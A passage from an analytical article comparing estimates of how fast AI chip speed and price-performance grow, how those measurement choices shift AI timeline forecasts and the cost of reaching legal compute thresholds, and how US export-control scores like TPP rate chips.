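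The 2023 study also estimated missing prices, which its predecessor had not done. When a chip had a release price, Epoch AI adjusted it for inflation and spread it over two years of use. For chips available only to rent, such as Google's TPUs, it took Google Cloud's rental price on one day in July 2023 and assumed a 40% profit margin. If the margin was actually 60% of the rental price, the hardware cost 40% of the rent instead of 60%, and these chips gave 1.5 times as much computation per dollar as the study calculated. This error would affect only the rental chips, so it would change the growth rate if they were mostly early or mostly late in the series.

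In 2024 Epoch AI turned its list into a public database and began leaving unknown values empty. The database includes chips that trained a notable model, chips that cloud companies rent out for AI, and chips whose descriptions, number formats or product families clearly show that they were designed for machine learning. The last criterion adds many chips that few people have used.

### MIT's narrower list

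Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT argue that that breadth gives too much weight to rarely used chips. They follow only Nvidia, which sells over 90% of datacentre GPUs by the figures they cite. They leave out consumer cards because those compete on graphics features as well as computing speed. They also expect new designs to appear first in expensive products.

The dataset covers 102 GPUs, from the Tesla C870, released in 2007 as part of a chip generation that began in 2006, to the B300, released in 2025. It leaves out "superchips", which combine a GPU with an ordinary processor. Its speeds come mainly from makers' documents, but some missing values are calculated, such as a tensor core's operations per cycle, which can be worked out from the chip's number of units and clock speed.

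Even this narrow, equally weighted list contains many obscure chips. Its 102 chips include the A100, the reduced A800 that Nvidia made for China, the small A2 and several models known only by part numbers, such as PG506-232. The criticism of Epoch AI therefore partly applies to this list too, although all its chips come from the dominant maker.

The study's second list has only the best GPU of each year, 18 in all. To choose them, Del Sozzo and colleagues average each chip's peak speeds in FP16, FP32 and FP64. FP16 dominates that average, contributing 990 of the H100's total of about 1,550 TFLOP/s. They also require a known price, which changes the chip chosen in at least one year. The main analysis uses the H100 NVL for 2023, but the comparison of makers, which doesn't need prices, uses a faster version of the H100.

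The choice of chips matters much more for FP64 than for FP16. In FP16, the best chips improved by 69% a year and the full list by 62%. In FP64, GPUs with more than eight FP64 units per processor block improved by 40% a year, while those with eight or fewer, which mostly use designs developed for graphics, improved by 20%.

Restricting the list to one maker can also change the growth rate substantially. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison, Nvidia's best GPU was 5.1 times as fast in FP16 as AMD's in 2017, but by 2025 AMD's was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. Nvidia's best FP16 speed rose about 18-fold over that period, or 44% a year, so AMD's must have risen about 100-fold, or nearly 80% a year. Much of AMD's gain was catching up, because it introduced its version of tensor cores three years after Nvidia. Taking the fastest chip from either maker gives 46% a year, close to the Nvidia rate.

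### Testing the two explanations

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their growth rates, without sparsity, with Epoch AI's:

| Measure | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 36% |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 28% |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 41% | 30% |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 31% | 30% |

The paper gives two reasons for the gap in speed. Epoch AI includes many more kinds of chip, and it separates tensor cores from ordinary units, while the paper combines them.

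Epoch AI publishes the speeds behind its trend, so we can test each reason separately. A least-squares line through the 124 ordinary FP32 speeds in its table rises 28% a year, which matches the published figure. The same calculation for parts of the table gives these rates:

| Chips from Epoch AI's table | Entries | Growth in FP32 speed per year |
|---|---|---|
| All makers, ordinary units | 124 | 28% |
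| Nvidia only, ordinary units | 85 | 31% |
| Nvidia consumer and workstation cards, ordinary units | 34 | 36% |
| Nvidia datacentre chips, ordinary units | 51 | 27% |
| Nvidia datacentre chips, tensor cores where listed | 51 | 55% |

Limiting Epoch AI's table to Nvidia's datacentre chips lowers its growth rate by one percentage point, so the table's wider range of chips can't explain why that rate is below the 51% that Del Sozzo and colleagues report. Using tensor-core speeds for the same 51 chips, and counting TF32 as FP32 as they do, doubles the rate to 55%, slightly above theirs. Almost the whole FP32 gap therefore comes from combining the two kinds of unit.

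Including more kinds of chips has little overall effect on the growth rate because two effects nearly cancel. Consumer and workstation cards raise the rate because the speed of their ordinary FP32 units grew faster than that of datacentre chips. This is probably because Nvidia was using more of the space on datacentre chips for tensor cores. Other makers' chips lower the rate because they appear in the FP32 data only from 2017 onwards and are slower on average than Nvidia's chips of the same age, which pulls down the later part of the trend line.

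Two Meta chips account for much of the second effect. The MTIA v2, from 2024, reaches only 2.8 TFLOP/s on its ordinary FP32 units, less than Nvidia's K20X reached in 2012, but it reaches 180 TFLOP/s on its FP16 matrix units, which do the work Meta designed it for. Leaving out this chip and its predecessor raises the growth rate for all makers from 28% to 30%. The table's ten versions of the V100 barely change the growth rate because they all date from 2017 to 2019, near the middle of the period.

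This supports part of Del Sozzo and colleagues' criticism. Ordinary FP32 speed is a poor measure of a chip built for matrix multiplication, and a broad list contains more such chips. But the remedy is to measure each chip on the units it uses for AI, which works for both broad and narrow lists.

The FP16 growth rate also depends on the starting year. Del Sozzo and colleagues' rule uses tensor-core speeds where available and FP32 speeds for chips without listed FP16 speeds. Applying it to the same 51 Nvidia datacentre chips gives growth of 58% a year. Removing the chips that need an FP32 substitute leaves 41, starting with the P100 of 2016, and growth falls to 44%. Including the older chips captures more of the one-time gains from FP16 hardware and tensor cores, so a forecaster should prefer the lower rate, or the even lower rate found by starting after tensor cores arrived.

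### Why the gap narrows per dollar

Prices in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data rose by about 15% a year, so 51% annual growth in FP32 speed amounts to 31% annual growth in speed per dollar (1.51 / 1.15 = 1.31).

The per-dollar rates use only the 68 GPUs with known prices, but this hardly affected the speed trend. When fitted to the same chips, the slope for speed equals the slope for speed per dollar plus the slope for price. For FP16 that is 0.342 + 0.138 = 0.480, or 61.6% a year for the 68 priced GPUs, compared with 62.3% for all 102. The prices of the other 34 could still have followed a different trend.

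Epoch AI's 30% comes from a separate calculation in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), which covers only leading datacentre hardware, not the broad list that produced the 28% and 36% growth in speed. To price each GPU, Epoch AI divides the price of Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX server by eight, then adjusts for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry.

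The comparison table uses this one figure for both formats. If it belonged with Epoch AI's speed trends, the same chips would have to rise in price by 5% a year based on the FP16 figures (1.36 / 1.30) and fall by 1.5% a year based on the FP32 figures (1.28 / 1.30), which is impossible.

The close match for FP32 is therefore partly a coincidence. Both per-dollar figures describe datacentre GPUs, but only one is specific to FP32, and only one is in constant dollars. With general inflation of 3% a year, Del Sozzo and colleagues' 31% would be 35% in constant dollars, and the gap between the two figures would widen from one percentage point to five.

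*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the cost of storing AI-generated content, recalculates the trend from Epoch AI's own hardware data. Using the dense matrix-unit FP16 speed of every datacentre GPU, it finds that the price per TFLOP/s falls 30% a year. This is not equivalent to Epoch AI's similar figure, because a 30% fall in price means that each dollar buys 43% more (1 / 0.70 = 1.43). That is much closer to the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT found for FP16. With each GPU's speed in the shortest format its tensor cores support, the price falls 41% a year and a dollar buys 69% more.

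### A broad list for measuring productivity

Economists have used an even broader list of chips to estimate how quickly AI computing gets cheaper. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI will raise productivity growth for a long time or only while businesses adopt it. Falling hardware costs matter to this question because a technology that keeps improving can keep raising productivity. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the economists' data come from TechPowerUp, an online database of mobile, desktop, workstation and datacentre GPUs, and measure speed only in FP32 on ordinary units. In these data, the price per TFLOP/s falls by about 24% a year.

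*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the falling price of computing performance with two graphics cards. One cost $349 in 2007 and delivered 0.3 TFLOP/s, and the other cost $299 in 2024 and delivered 15.1 TFLOP/s. The price per TFLOP/s fell from $1,163 to about $20, a 59-fold drop in 17 years.

That works out to an ordinary percentage fall of 21% a year. The 24% is the logarithmic rate, ln 59 / 17, which Nordhaus also uses. Del Sozzo and colleagues also quote 23% yearly growth in speed and a 1% yearly fall in card prices. These figures fit this reading, because logarithmic rates add exactly and the two sum to 24%. Speed per dollar therefore grew about 27% a year, not the 32% that an ordinary 24% price fall would imply.

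The example also keeps the price of a card roughly constant, although prices of leading GPUs rose dramatically, according to the same paper. A cheap consumer card is a reasonable guide to what a household or small business can buy. Large AI models mostly run in datacentres on tensor cores, so Del Sozzo and colleagues' 41% is the better guide to past changes in the cost of running them.

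## What the choices do to a forecast

Forecasters use hardware trends to put dates on events, such as the year when a company will be able to afford a certain training run. Suppose a developer can afford C operations today and needs N. If computing per dollar grows by a fraction g each year and the developer's spending by a fraction s, the wait in years is

T = ln(N / C) / (ln(1 + g) + ln(1 + s))

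With growth of 49% a year and flat spending, for example, a hundredfold gain takes 4.605 / 0.399, or about 11.5 years.

### From a trend to a date

The formula gives the right date only if four premises hold, and measurement choices threaten each of them.

1. The trend measures computing that the developer can use. Peak speed is misleading here if the share of the peak that programs reach changes over time. So is a series that follows each chip's shortest number format while the developer still trains in 16 bits.
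2. Whatever caused the past growth will continue. The start date matters most for this premise. A series that begins before tensor cores existed counts their arrival as part of the yearly rate.
3. The forecaster knows how many operations the task needs. Mixing up multiply-accumulates and FLOP puts the target off by a factor of two, although uncertainty about the task itself is usually far larger.
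4. Spending follows the stated path. A budget buys different amounts of computing at Nvidia's price, at Google's cost and at a rental rate. Combining nominal growth in spending with constant-dollar growth in performance per dollar also counts inflation as extra computing.

A commenter in the online discussion of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* raised a more basic objection to the premise about causes. It rests on Rock's law, the observation that each generation of chip factory costs much more than the last. If computing became cheaper because the industry spent a growing share of the economy on factories, that share must eventually stop growing. By the commenter's estimate, holding it steady would slow progress about sixfold, lengthening a doubling time of 3.5 years to about twenty. This is a serious problem for a forecast that runs to 2050, but less so for one that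 runs to 2030, because chip factories still take up a small share of the economy.

### How long a hundredfold gain takes

The time needed for a hundredfold gain varies widely across the growth rates from the earlier sections. The last column is for a forecaster who needs programs to run at 100 times today's peak speed but forgets that they reach only 40% of the peak. It shows how many years too early the forecast would be.

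| Trend | Growth per year | Years to a hundredfold gain | Error from ignoring 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, Huang's law | 138% | 5.3 | 1.1 years |
| FP16 speed, Nvidia datacentre chips | 62% | 9.5 | 1.9 years |
| Speed, Epoch AI's AI chips | 36% | 15.0 | 3.0 years |
| Performance per dollar, chips bought since 2023 | 49% | 11.5 | 2.3 years |
| FP16 performance per dollar, Nvidia datacentre chips | 41% | 13.4 | 2.7 years |
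| Performance per dollar, leading datacentre chips | 30% | 17.5 | 3.5 years |

At 49% growth a year, the utilisation error shifts the forecast date by 2.3 years whether the gain is tenfold or thousandfold, but an error in the growth rate shifts it further for larger gains. If the true rate is 30% and the forecaster uses 49%, the date is 3 years too early for a tenfold gain, 6 years for a hundredfold gain and 9 years for a thousandfold gain.

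Even a single study leaves a wide range of forecasts. The 90% interval around the 49% figure is 36% to 66% a year, which puts a hundredfold gain between 9 and 15 years away. The choice of number format can matter even more. Epoch AI's 2022 study lists three doubling times from Bergal (2019) for speed per dollar: 4.4 years in FP32, 3.0 in FP16 and 1.8 in FP16 with fused multiply-adds. At those rates, a hundredfold gain would take 29, 20 or 12 years.

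A one-time gain does the most damage when it looks like part of a steady trend. The fourfold gain from moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, for example, contributed 19% a year to Huang's law over eight years. Suppose that speed at a fixed format grows 36% a year over the same period. The combined series then grows 62% a year (1.36 × 1.19). (The match with the rate for Nvidia's datacentre chips is a coincidence.)

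Extending the combined series predicts a hundredfold gain in 9.5 years. That requires number formats to keep shrinking at the same pace, from 4 bits to about three-quarters of a bit. If formats stay at 4 bits, the gain takes 15 years. If they shrink once more, to 2 bits, and this doubles speed, the gain takes 12.7 years, which is one doubling time sooner.

### Cotra's biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that became one of the best-known AI forecasts built on a hardware trend. It estimated when someone would be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra guessed the computing required from six biological "anchors", including the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime and all the computation in animal brains over the course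 of evolution. She then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to find when that computing would become affordable.

The anchors' estimates of the compute required span more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. One order of magnitude takes 5.8 years of hardware progress at 49% a year and 8.8 years at 30%, so hardware alone would need more than a century to cross the whole range.

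Cotra assumed that around 2025 the computing a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year. Epoch AI notes that this was slower than Moore's law but faster than the doubling every 3 to 4 years that she estimated for 2008 to 2018. Epoch AI's 2022 study then seemed to confirm her assumption closely, with a doubling time of 2.46 years, but it measured FP32 speed on consumer and professional graphics cards. The later annual rates of 30%, 41% and 49% correspond to doubling times of 2.6, 2.0 and 1.7 years, so Cotra's figure is near the slow end.

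Her starting level was also slightly low. She assumed a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, at about one-third utilisation. At that utilisation, an H100 rented for $1.70 an hour, the going rate for a one-year contract in October 2025, delivers 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar at 16-bit precision. After adjusting for inflation since 2020, the gap is roughly twofold, which by itself would make the forecast about 2.5 years too late.

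Cotra also assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, which would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP at her prices. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Renting H100s at $1.70 an hour to do that run at 16-bit precision would have cost about $600 million. Cotra therefore somewhat overestimated spending and somewhat underestimated computing per dollar, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

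Other forecasters did worse on the same inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with those of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, in a 2022 tournament. Their median forecasts imply that the price of computing halves only every 4.1 years, so a dollar buys 18% more computing each year. They also expected the most expensive training run to cost only about $35 million by the end of 2024.

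A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how much the hardware rate matters. Her median date was about 2053. From 2025 to 2053, growth of 32% a year multiplies computing per dollar by about 2,350. Spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output, then grows 3% a year with the economy, for a total rise of about 530-fold. Algorithmic progress of 30% a year adds a factor of 1,550. Multiplied together, the three factors give a gain of about 2 billion. The table shows when the model reaches the same gain if one input changes.

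| Changed input | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2053 |
| Performance per dollar grows 30% a year | 2054 |
| Performance per dollar grows 41% a year | 2050 |
| Performance per dollar grows 49% a year | 2048 |
| Algorithmic progress of 200% a year | 2037 |

This version leaves out Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress, so the last date is probably too early for her full model. Still, the most favourable current hardware rate moves the forecast by five years, and the algorithmic rate moves it by about sixteen.

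The later revisions fit this pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, recounts that Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to let AI speed up AI research, and got 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked the assumptions against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computing power (operations adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. With the new numbers, Davidson's model gave 2030.

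Astral Codex Ten judges that both forecasts were fairly close on hardware prices and spending, and attributes the miss mainly to algorithms, which improved 200% a year instead of 30%. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Longer training runs, which neither forecast included, explain some of the rest.

The algorithmic error also began with a choice of what to measure. Cotra relied mostly on a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 result halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected researchers to improve faster on a simple benchmark than on a transformative task. Later work found instead that algorithms improved much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

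### The cost of reaching a legal threshold

A law that applies above a fixed number of operations gets cheaper to trigger every year. In 2024 Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, and 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a US executive order that has since been revoked. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed that a developer rents H100s for $2 an hour, trains in FP8 and reaches 40% of the chip's peak:

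1. The dense FP8 peak is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and 40% of that is 8 × 10^14.
2. Over an hour of 3,600 seconds, one chip performs 2.88 × 10^18 FLOP.
3. Reaching 10^26 FLOP therefore takes 34.7 million chip-hours.
4. At $2 an hour, these cost $69.4 million. Reaching 10^25 costs a tenth of that, or $6.94 million.

Clark then added half again for bugs and hardware failures, which gave $104 million and $10.4 million. The figures below leave out that allowance.

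The weak point is combining FP8 with 40% utilisation. Clark supported the 40% with the 46% that Google reported for PaLM, but Google calculated its figure from a 16-bit peak. The large FP8 runs with published figures, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Behemoth, reached only about 20% of the FP8 peak. At 20%, an FP8 run costs as much as a 16-bit run at 40%, so the 16-bit estimate is safer even for developers who use FP8. Using that estimate doubles the cost of 10^26 FLOP to $139 million.

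Clark also estimated the cost using the older A100 at 16-bit precision and $0.80 an hour, and got $119 million. He assumed 60% utilisation, for which he had only anecdotal evidence. At 40%, the cost would be $178 million.

Rental prices are the other uncertain input. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts H100 rents at $2.50 to $3.10 an hour in early 2024 for what appears to be a one-year contract, so Clark's $2 assumed a substantial bulk discount. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year contracts fell to $1.70 by October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in October 2026 completed rentals from specialised cloud companies averaged $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

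| Price per H100-hour | 10^26 FLOP in FP8 | 10^26 FLOP in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (Clark, 2024) | $69 million | $139 million |
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $59 million | $118 million |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $82 million | $163 million |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | $95 million | $190 million |
| $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | $123 million | $245 million |

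Reaching 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth as much in each case. With 16-bit arithmetic and the price of completed rentals, the cost is 2.7 times Clark's original estimate. The number format contributes a factor of 2 and the higher rental price a factor of 1.37.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in the ageing chip's rental price to a surge in demand, particularly from AI agents, and to costlier memory chips, which made new servers expensive and led some operators to delay installing them. The shortage may be easing. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

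These swings make a short series of rental prices a poor basis for estimating a growth rate. From early 2024 to October 2025, falling H100 rents meant that a dollar bought about 35% more computing each year. If the series ends in March 2026 instead, the increase is 9% a year.

A developer can also rent a newer chip. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' composite index was $3.68 an hour for the B200 and about $2.80 for the H100. At 40% of each chip's peak 16-bit throughput, 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $116 million on B200s and $195 million on H100s. Continuing to price a threshold on H100s therefore overstates the cost for developers who can use newer chips.

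The next table starts from $190 million for 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and lowers the cost as performance per dollar improves, in constant dollars.

| Year | 10^25 FLOP, 30% growth | 10^25 FLOP, 49% growth | 10^26 FLOP, 30% growth | 10^26 FLOP, 49% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $19 million | $19 million | $190 million | $190 million |
| 2031 | $5.1 million | $2.6 million | $51 million | $26 million |
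| 2036 | $1.4 million | $0.4 million | $14 million | $3.5 million |

At the faster rate, 49% a year, the cost of 10^26 FLOP will take 5.8 years to fall to what 10^25 costs now. At the slower rate, it will take 8.8 years. A successful move to FP8 could halve the cost again. Adding that gain to the 49% rate double counts little, because the score behind the rate multiplies speed by bit width and so largely excludes speed gained by using fewer bits.

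The faster rate has some support from a longer period. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar over nine years, which is also about 49% a year. But this compares only two chips, and the P100 had no tensor cores, so part of the gain won't recur. Over a decade, a rate between 30% and 49% seems more likely than a higher one.

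The projection also assumes that rents fall as fast as the cost of buying computing power. Evidence on training costs suggests that they do over long periods. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) priced the same kind of training runs in two ways, from detailed hardware costs and from cloud rental rates. The rental method gave costs about twice as high on average, but costs grew at similar rates under both methods, rising 2.6-fold a year under the rental method. According to the study, cloud prices probably overstate what most leading developers pay, because these developers own their chips or rent them under private agreements. A developer whose costs are half the rental rate reaches any given cost 1.7 years sooner at 49% growth, or 2.6 years sooner at 30%.

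### Whether spending and algorithms swamp hardware

Cotra's forecast suggests that the difference between hardware rates of 30% and 49% may hardly matter if companies multiply their spending every year and algorithms improve threefold. Epoch AI has broken down the growth in leading models' training compute since 2018 by source. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of growth | Multiple per year | Share |
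|---|---|---|
| More chips per training run | 1.69 | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% |

These multiply to 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measures directly, because some models lack data on one or more of the sources. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 also changes the split, raising the growth in chip speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year and its share to about a third. Epoch AI left out utilisation, which might add a further 1.1-fold a year, because only 22 models had estimates for it.

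Splitting the growth in training compute into spending and computing per dollar gives hardware a slightly smaller role. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard shows training compute growing 5-fold a year since 2020 and training costs growing 3.5-fold. Each dollar therefore bought about 1.43 times as much computing each year as the year before, and spending accounts for 78% of the growth. This split counts longer training runs as spending, because every extra hour on a chip costs money.

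The objection is correct for the next few years. If spending keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, training compute rises a hundredfold in 2.8 years with hardware growth of 49% a year, and in 3.0 years with growth of 30%. The six-year gap in the first table shrinks to three months. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the gap for effective computing power is about one month.

Spending can't grow that fast for long, though. At that rate, the cost of a training run would go from $1 billion today to more than 1% of US economic output in under five years. If spending then grew only with the economy, at 3% a year, another hundredfold gain in training compute would take 10.7 years at the faster hardware rate and 15.8 at the slower one.

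Training runs also can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. Developers usually have little reason to train for longer than nine months, because one who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. If runs stopped getting longer, the share of growth that comes from faster chips would rise from 27% to 40%, unless developers compensated by using more chips.

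The objection is weakest for legal thresholds. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^26 FLOP more capable without lowering the price of that compute. Rising budgets bring the largest developers over a threshold quickly, but when a smaller developer with a fixed budget reaches it depends entirely on hardware prices. A developer with $5 million to spend on a 16-bit training run will reach 10^25 FLOP in 3.3 years if compute per dollar grows 49% a year, and in 5.1 years if it grows 30%.

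## How export controls rate a chip

Training thresholds apply when a developer uses chips, but export controls apply earlier, when a company wants to ship them abroad. Officials therefore need a score they can calculate from a data sheet. The United States has used three such scores since the early 1990s, which differ mainly in how much weight they give to arithmetic on numbers with few bits.

### Scores from before AI chips

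Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) gave each operation a weight of 1/3 + w/96, where w is the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation counted half as much as a 64-bit operation, which had a weight of 1. In April 2006, the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP).

APP counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies each processor's speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long list of numbers, and by 0.3 if it isn't. The computer's score is the sum over all its processors.

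The table shows how much one operation at each bit width counts relative to a 64-bit operation. Total Processing Performance (TPP) is the score that US rules now use for AI chips.

| Bits | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

APP suits scientific simulations that run in FP64, but it leaves out nearly all the work an AI chip does. The H100 reaches 67 TFLOP/s in FP64 and the newer B300 only 1.3, so by this measure the B300 is about a fiftieth as powerful as the H100 and ties with Nvidia's K20X from 2012. A chip with no FP64 hardware would score zero, however fast it trained AI models.

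### Total Processing Performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted AI chips in October 2022, with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule multiplied a chip's speed by the bit width of the operation, and BIS later named the product TPP. A full definition appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

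TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The 2 in the formula matches data sheets, which count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so an exporter can usually multiply the listed dense speed by the bit length. When the two numbers being multiplied differ in length, the longer one sets the bit length, so an 8-bit number times a 4-bit number counts as 8-bit work. The format of the running total doesn't affect the bit length.

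Multiplying by the bit length lets a single line cover every number format. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or with 600 trillion 8-bit ones. The H100, like most chips, gets the same score in FP16 and FP8, about 15,832. The B300 is an exception:

| Format | B300 speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 14,000 | 56,000 |
| FP8 | 4,500 | 36,000 |
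| INT8 | 330 | 2,640 |
| FP64 | 1.3 | 83 |

The rule uses a chip's highest score across number formats, which prevents makers from choosing a format that gives a low score. Otherwise, Nvidia could declare a score of 83 for one of the world's fastest AI chips.

The rule also uses dense speeds only, so a chip gets no extra points for sparsity, which few developers use.

TPP uses the highest speed the maker claims, so it has the same weaknesses as data sheets. AMD's MI300X, for example, has a higher TPP than the H100 but was slower in SemiAnalysis' test.

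A limit on TPP alone would invite makers to sell many small chips instead of one large one. Since 2023 the rules have therefore also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's dies in square millimetres. Only area made with modern "non-planar" transistors counts. The rules put chips in two groups:

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
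| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Datacentre chips in the lower group, 3A090.b, can qualify for a licence exception that isn't available to those in 3A090.a. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, fall outside both groups unless their TPP is at least 4,800.

Under the density test, the rule would still cover an H100 split into nine equal chips and sold separately, because each chip would have a TPP of about 1,760 and the full H100's density of 19. If the H100 were split into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583 and the rule would not cover it. But the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips, which is slower and more expensive than having the same circuits on one die.

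### Chips that fit under the lines

These scores come from the makers' published dense speeds and the sizes of the dies:

| Chip | Peak speed used (TFLOP/s) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 (FP16) | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 (FP8) | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 296 (FP8) | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| L20 | 239 (FP8) | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 |
| L2 | 193 (FP8) | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 |

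The A100's TPP is 4% above the 4,800 threshold and its performance density is 2% above the 5.92 threshold, which suggests that BIS chose both numbers to cover it. The H20, L20 and L2, which Nvidia designed mainly for export, are each just below a different threshold. The H20's TPP is 1.3% under 2,400, the L20's performance density is 2% under 3.2, and the L2's TPP is 3.5% under 1,600. Nvidia's RTX 4090 D, a gaming card for China, has a TPP of about 4,707, which is 2% under 4,800.

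Each generation of export chips kept whatever the rules of the time did not measure. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that both scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 was exactly at 600 and the H100 at 900. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by cutting the links to 400 and leaving the speed of AI arithmetic alone. (It also cut the H800's FP64 speed.)

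The H800 therefore had the same TPP as the H100, and the rule reduced its AI performance only through slower links. DeepSeek's V3 run on H800s reached about the same share of peak speed as Meta's runs on H100s. The slower links still mattered, since DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to reduce traffic between chips, but they mattered far less than losing most of the chip's arithmetic speed would have.

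In October 2023, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original test with simpler ones that did not depend on link speed. The rule now covered both the A800 and the H800. Slowing the A800 by 4% would have brought its TPP under 4,800, but the chip would still have been in the lower group. A chip with a die that large needed a TPP below 2,400 to fall outside both groups.

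The H20 meets that limit with an H100-sized die on which Nvidia disabled much of the arithmetic hardware. The disabled area still counts in the density calculation, which helps the chip pass that test too. The new rule did not limit memory, and the H20 has 4.0 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with the H100's 3.35. It has 15% of the H100's TPP, but it could generate tokens for a single user about 19% faster when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck.

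The H20 also shows an ambiguity in the definition of TPP, under which exporters add up the scores of all processing units on a chip. The H20's units other than its tensor cores reach 44 TFLOP/s in FP32, worth another 1,408 points. Adding these to the tensor cores' score would give 3,776, well over the threshold. Nvidia sold the chip in China without a licence at first, so the accepted reading evidently counts only the tensor cores. This is reasonable, because the two kinds of unit share data paths and power and probably can't both run at full speed.

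In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, which the published thresholds did not include.

### The rules in December 2026

The TPP and density thresholds above come from BIS's February 2025 text. BIS has since changed which countries and uses they apply to, most recently with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. Neither BIS's summary of that rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of changes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions a change to the thresholds.

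The November rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, companies were to start complying with most of it on May 15, 2025. BIS announced that month that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. Morrison Foerster notes that a few provisions survive, including a licence exception for companies that manufacture AI chips. Licence requirements now apply to several groups of countries, including those under US arms embargoes, such as China. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers them likely routes for diverting chips.

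For China, the main change came with the H200. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it there in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra recounts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now considers each application individually, instead of presuming denial, if the chip meets two limits:

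- Its TPP is below 21,000.
- Its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

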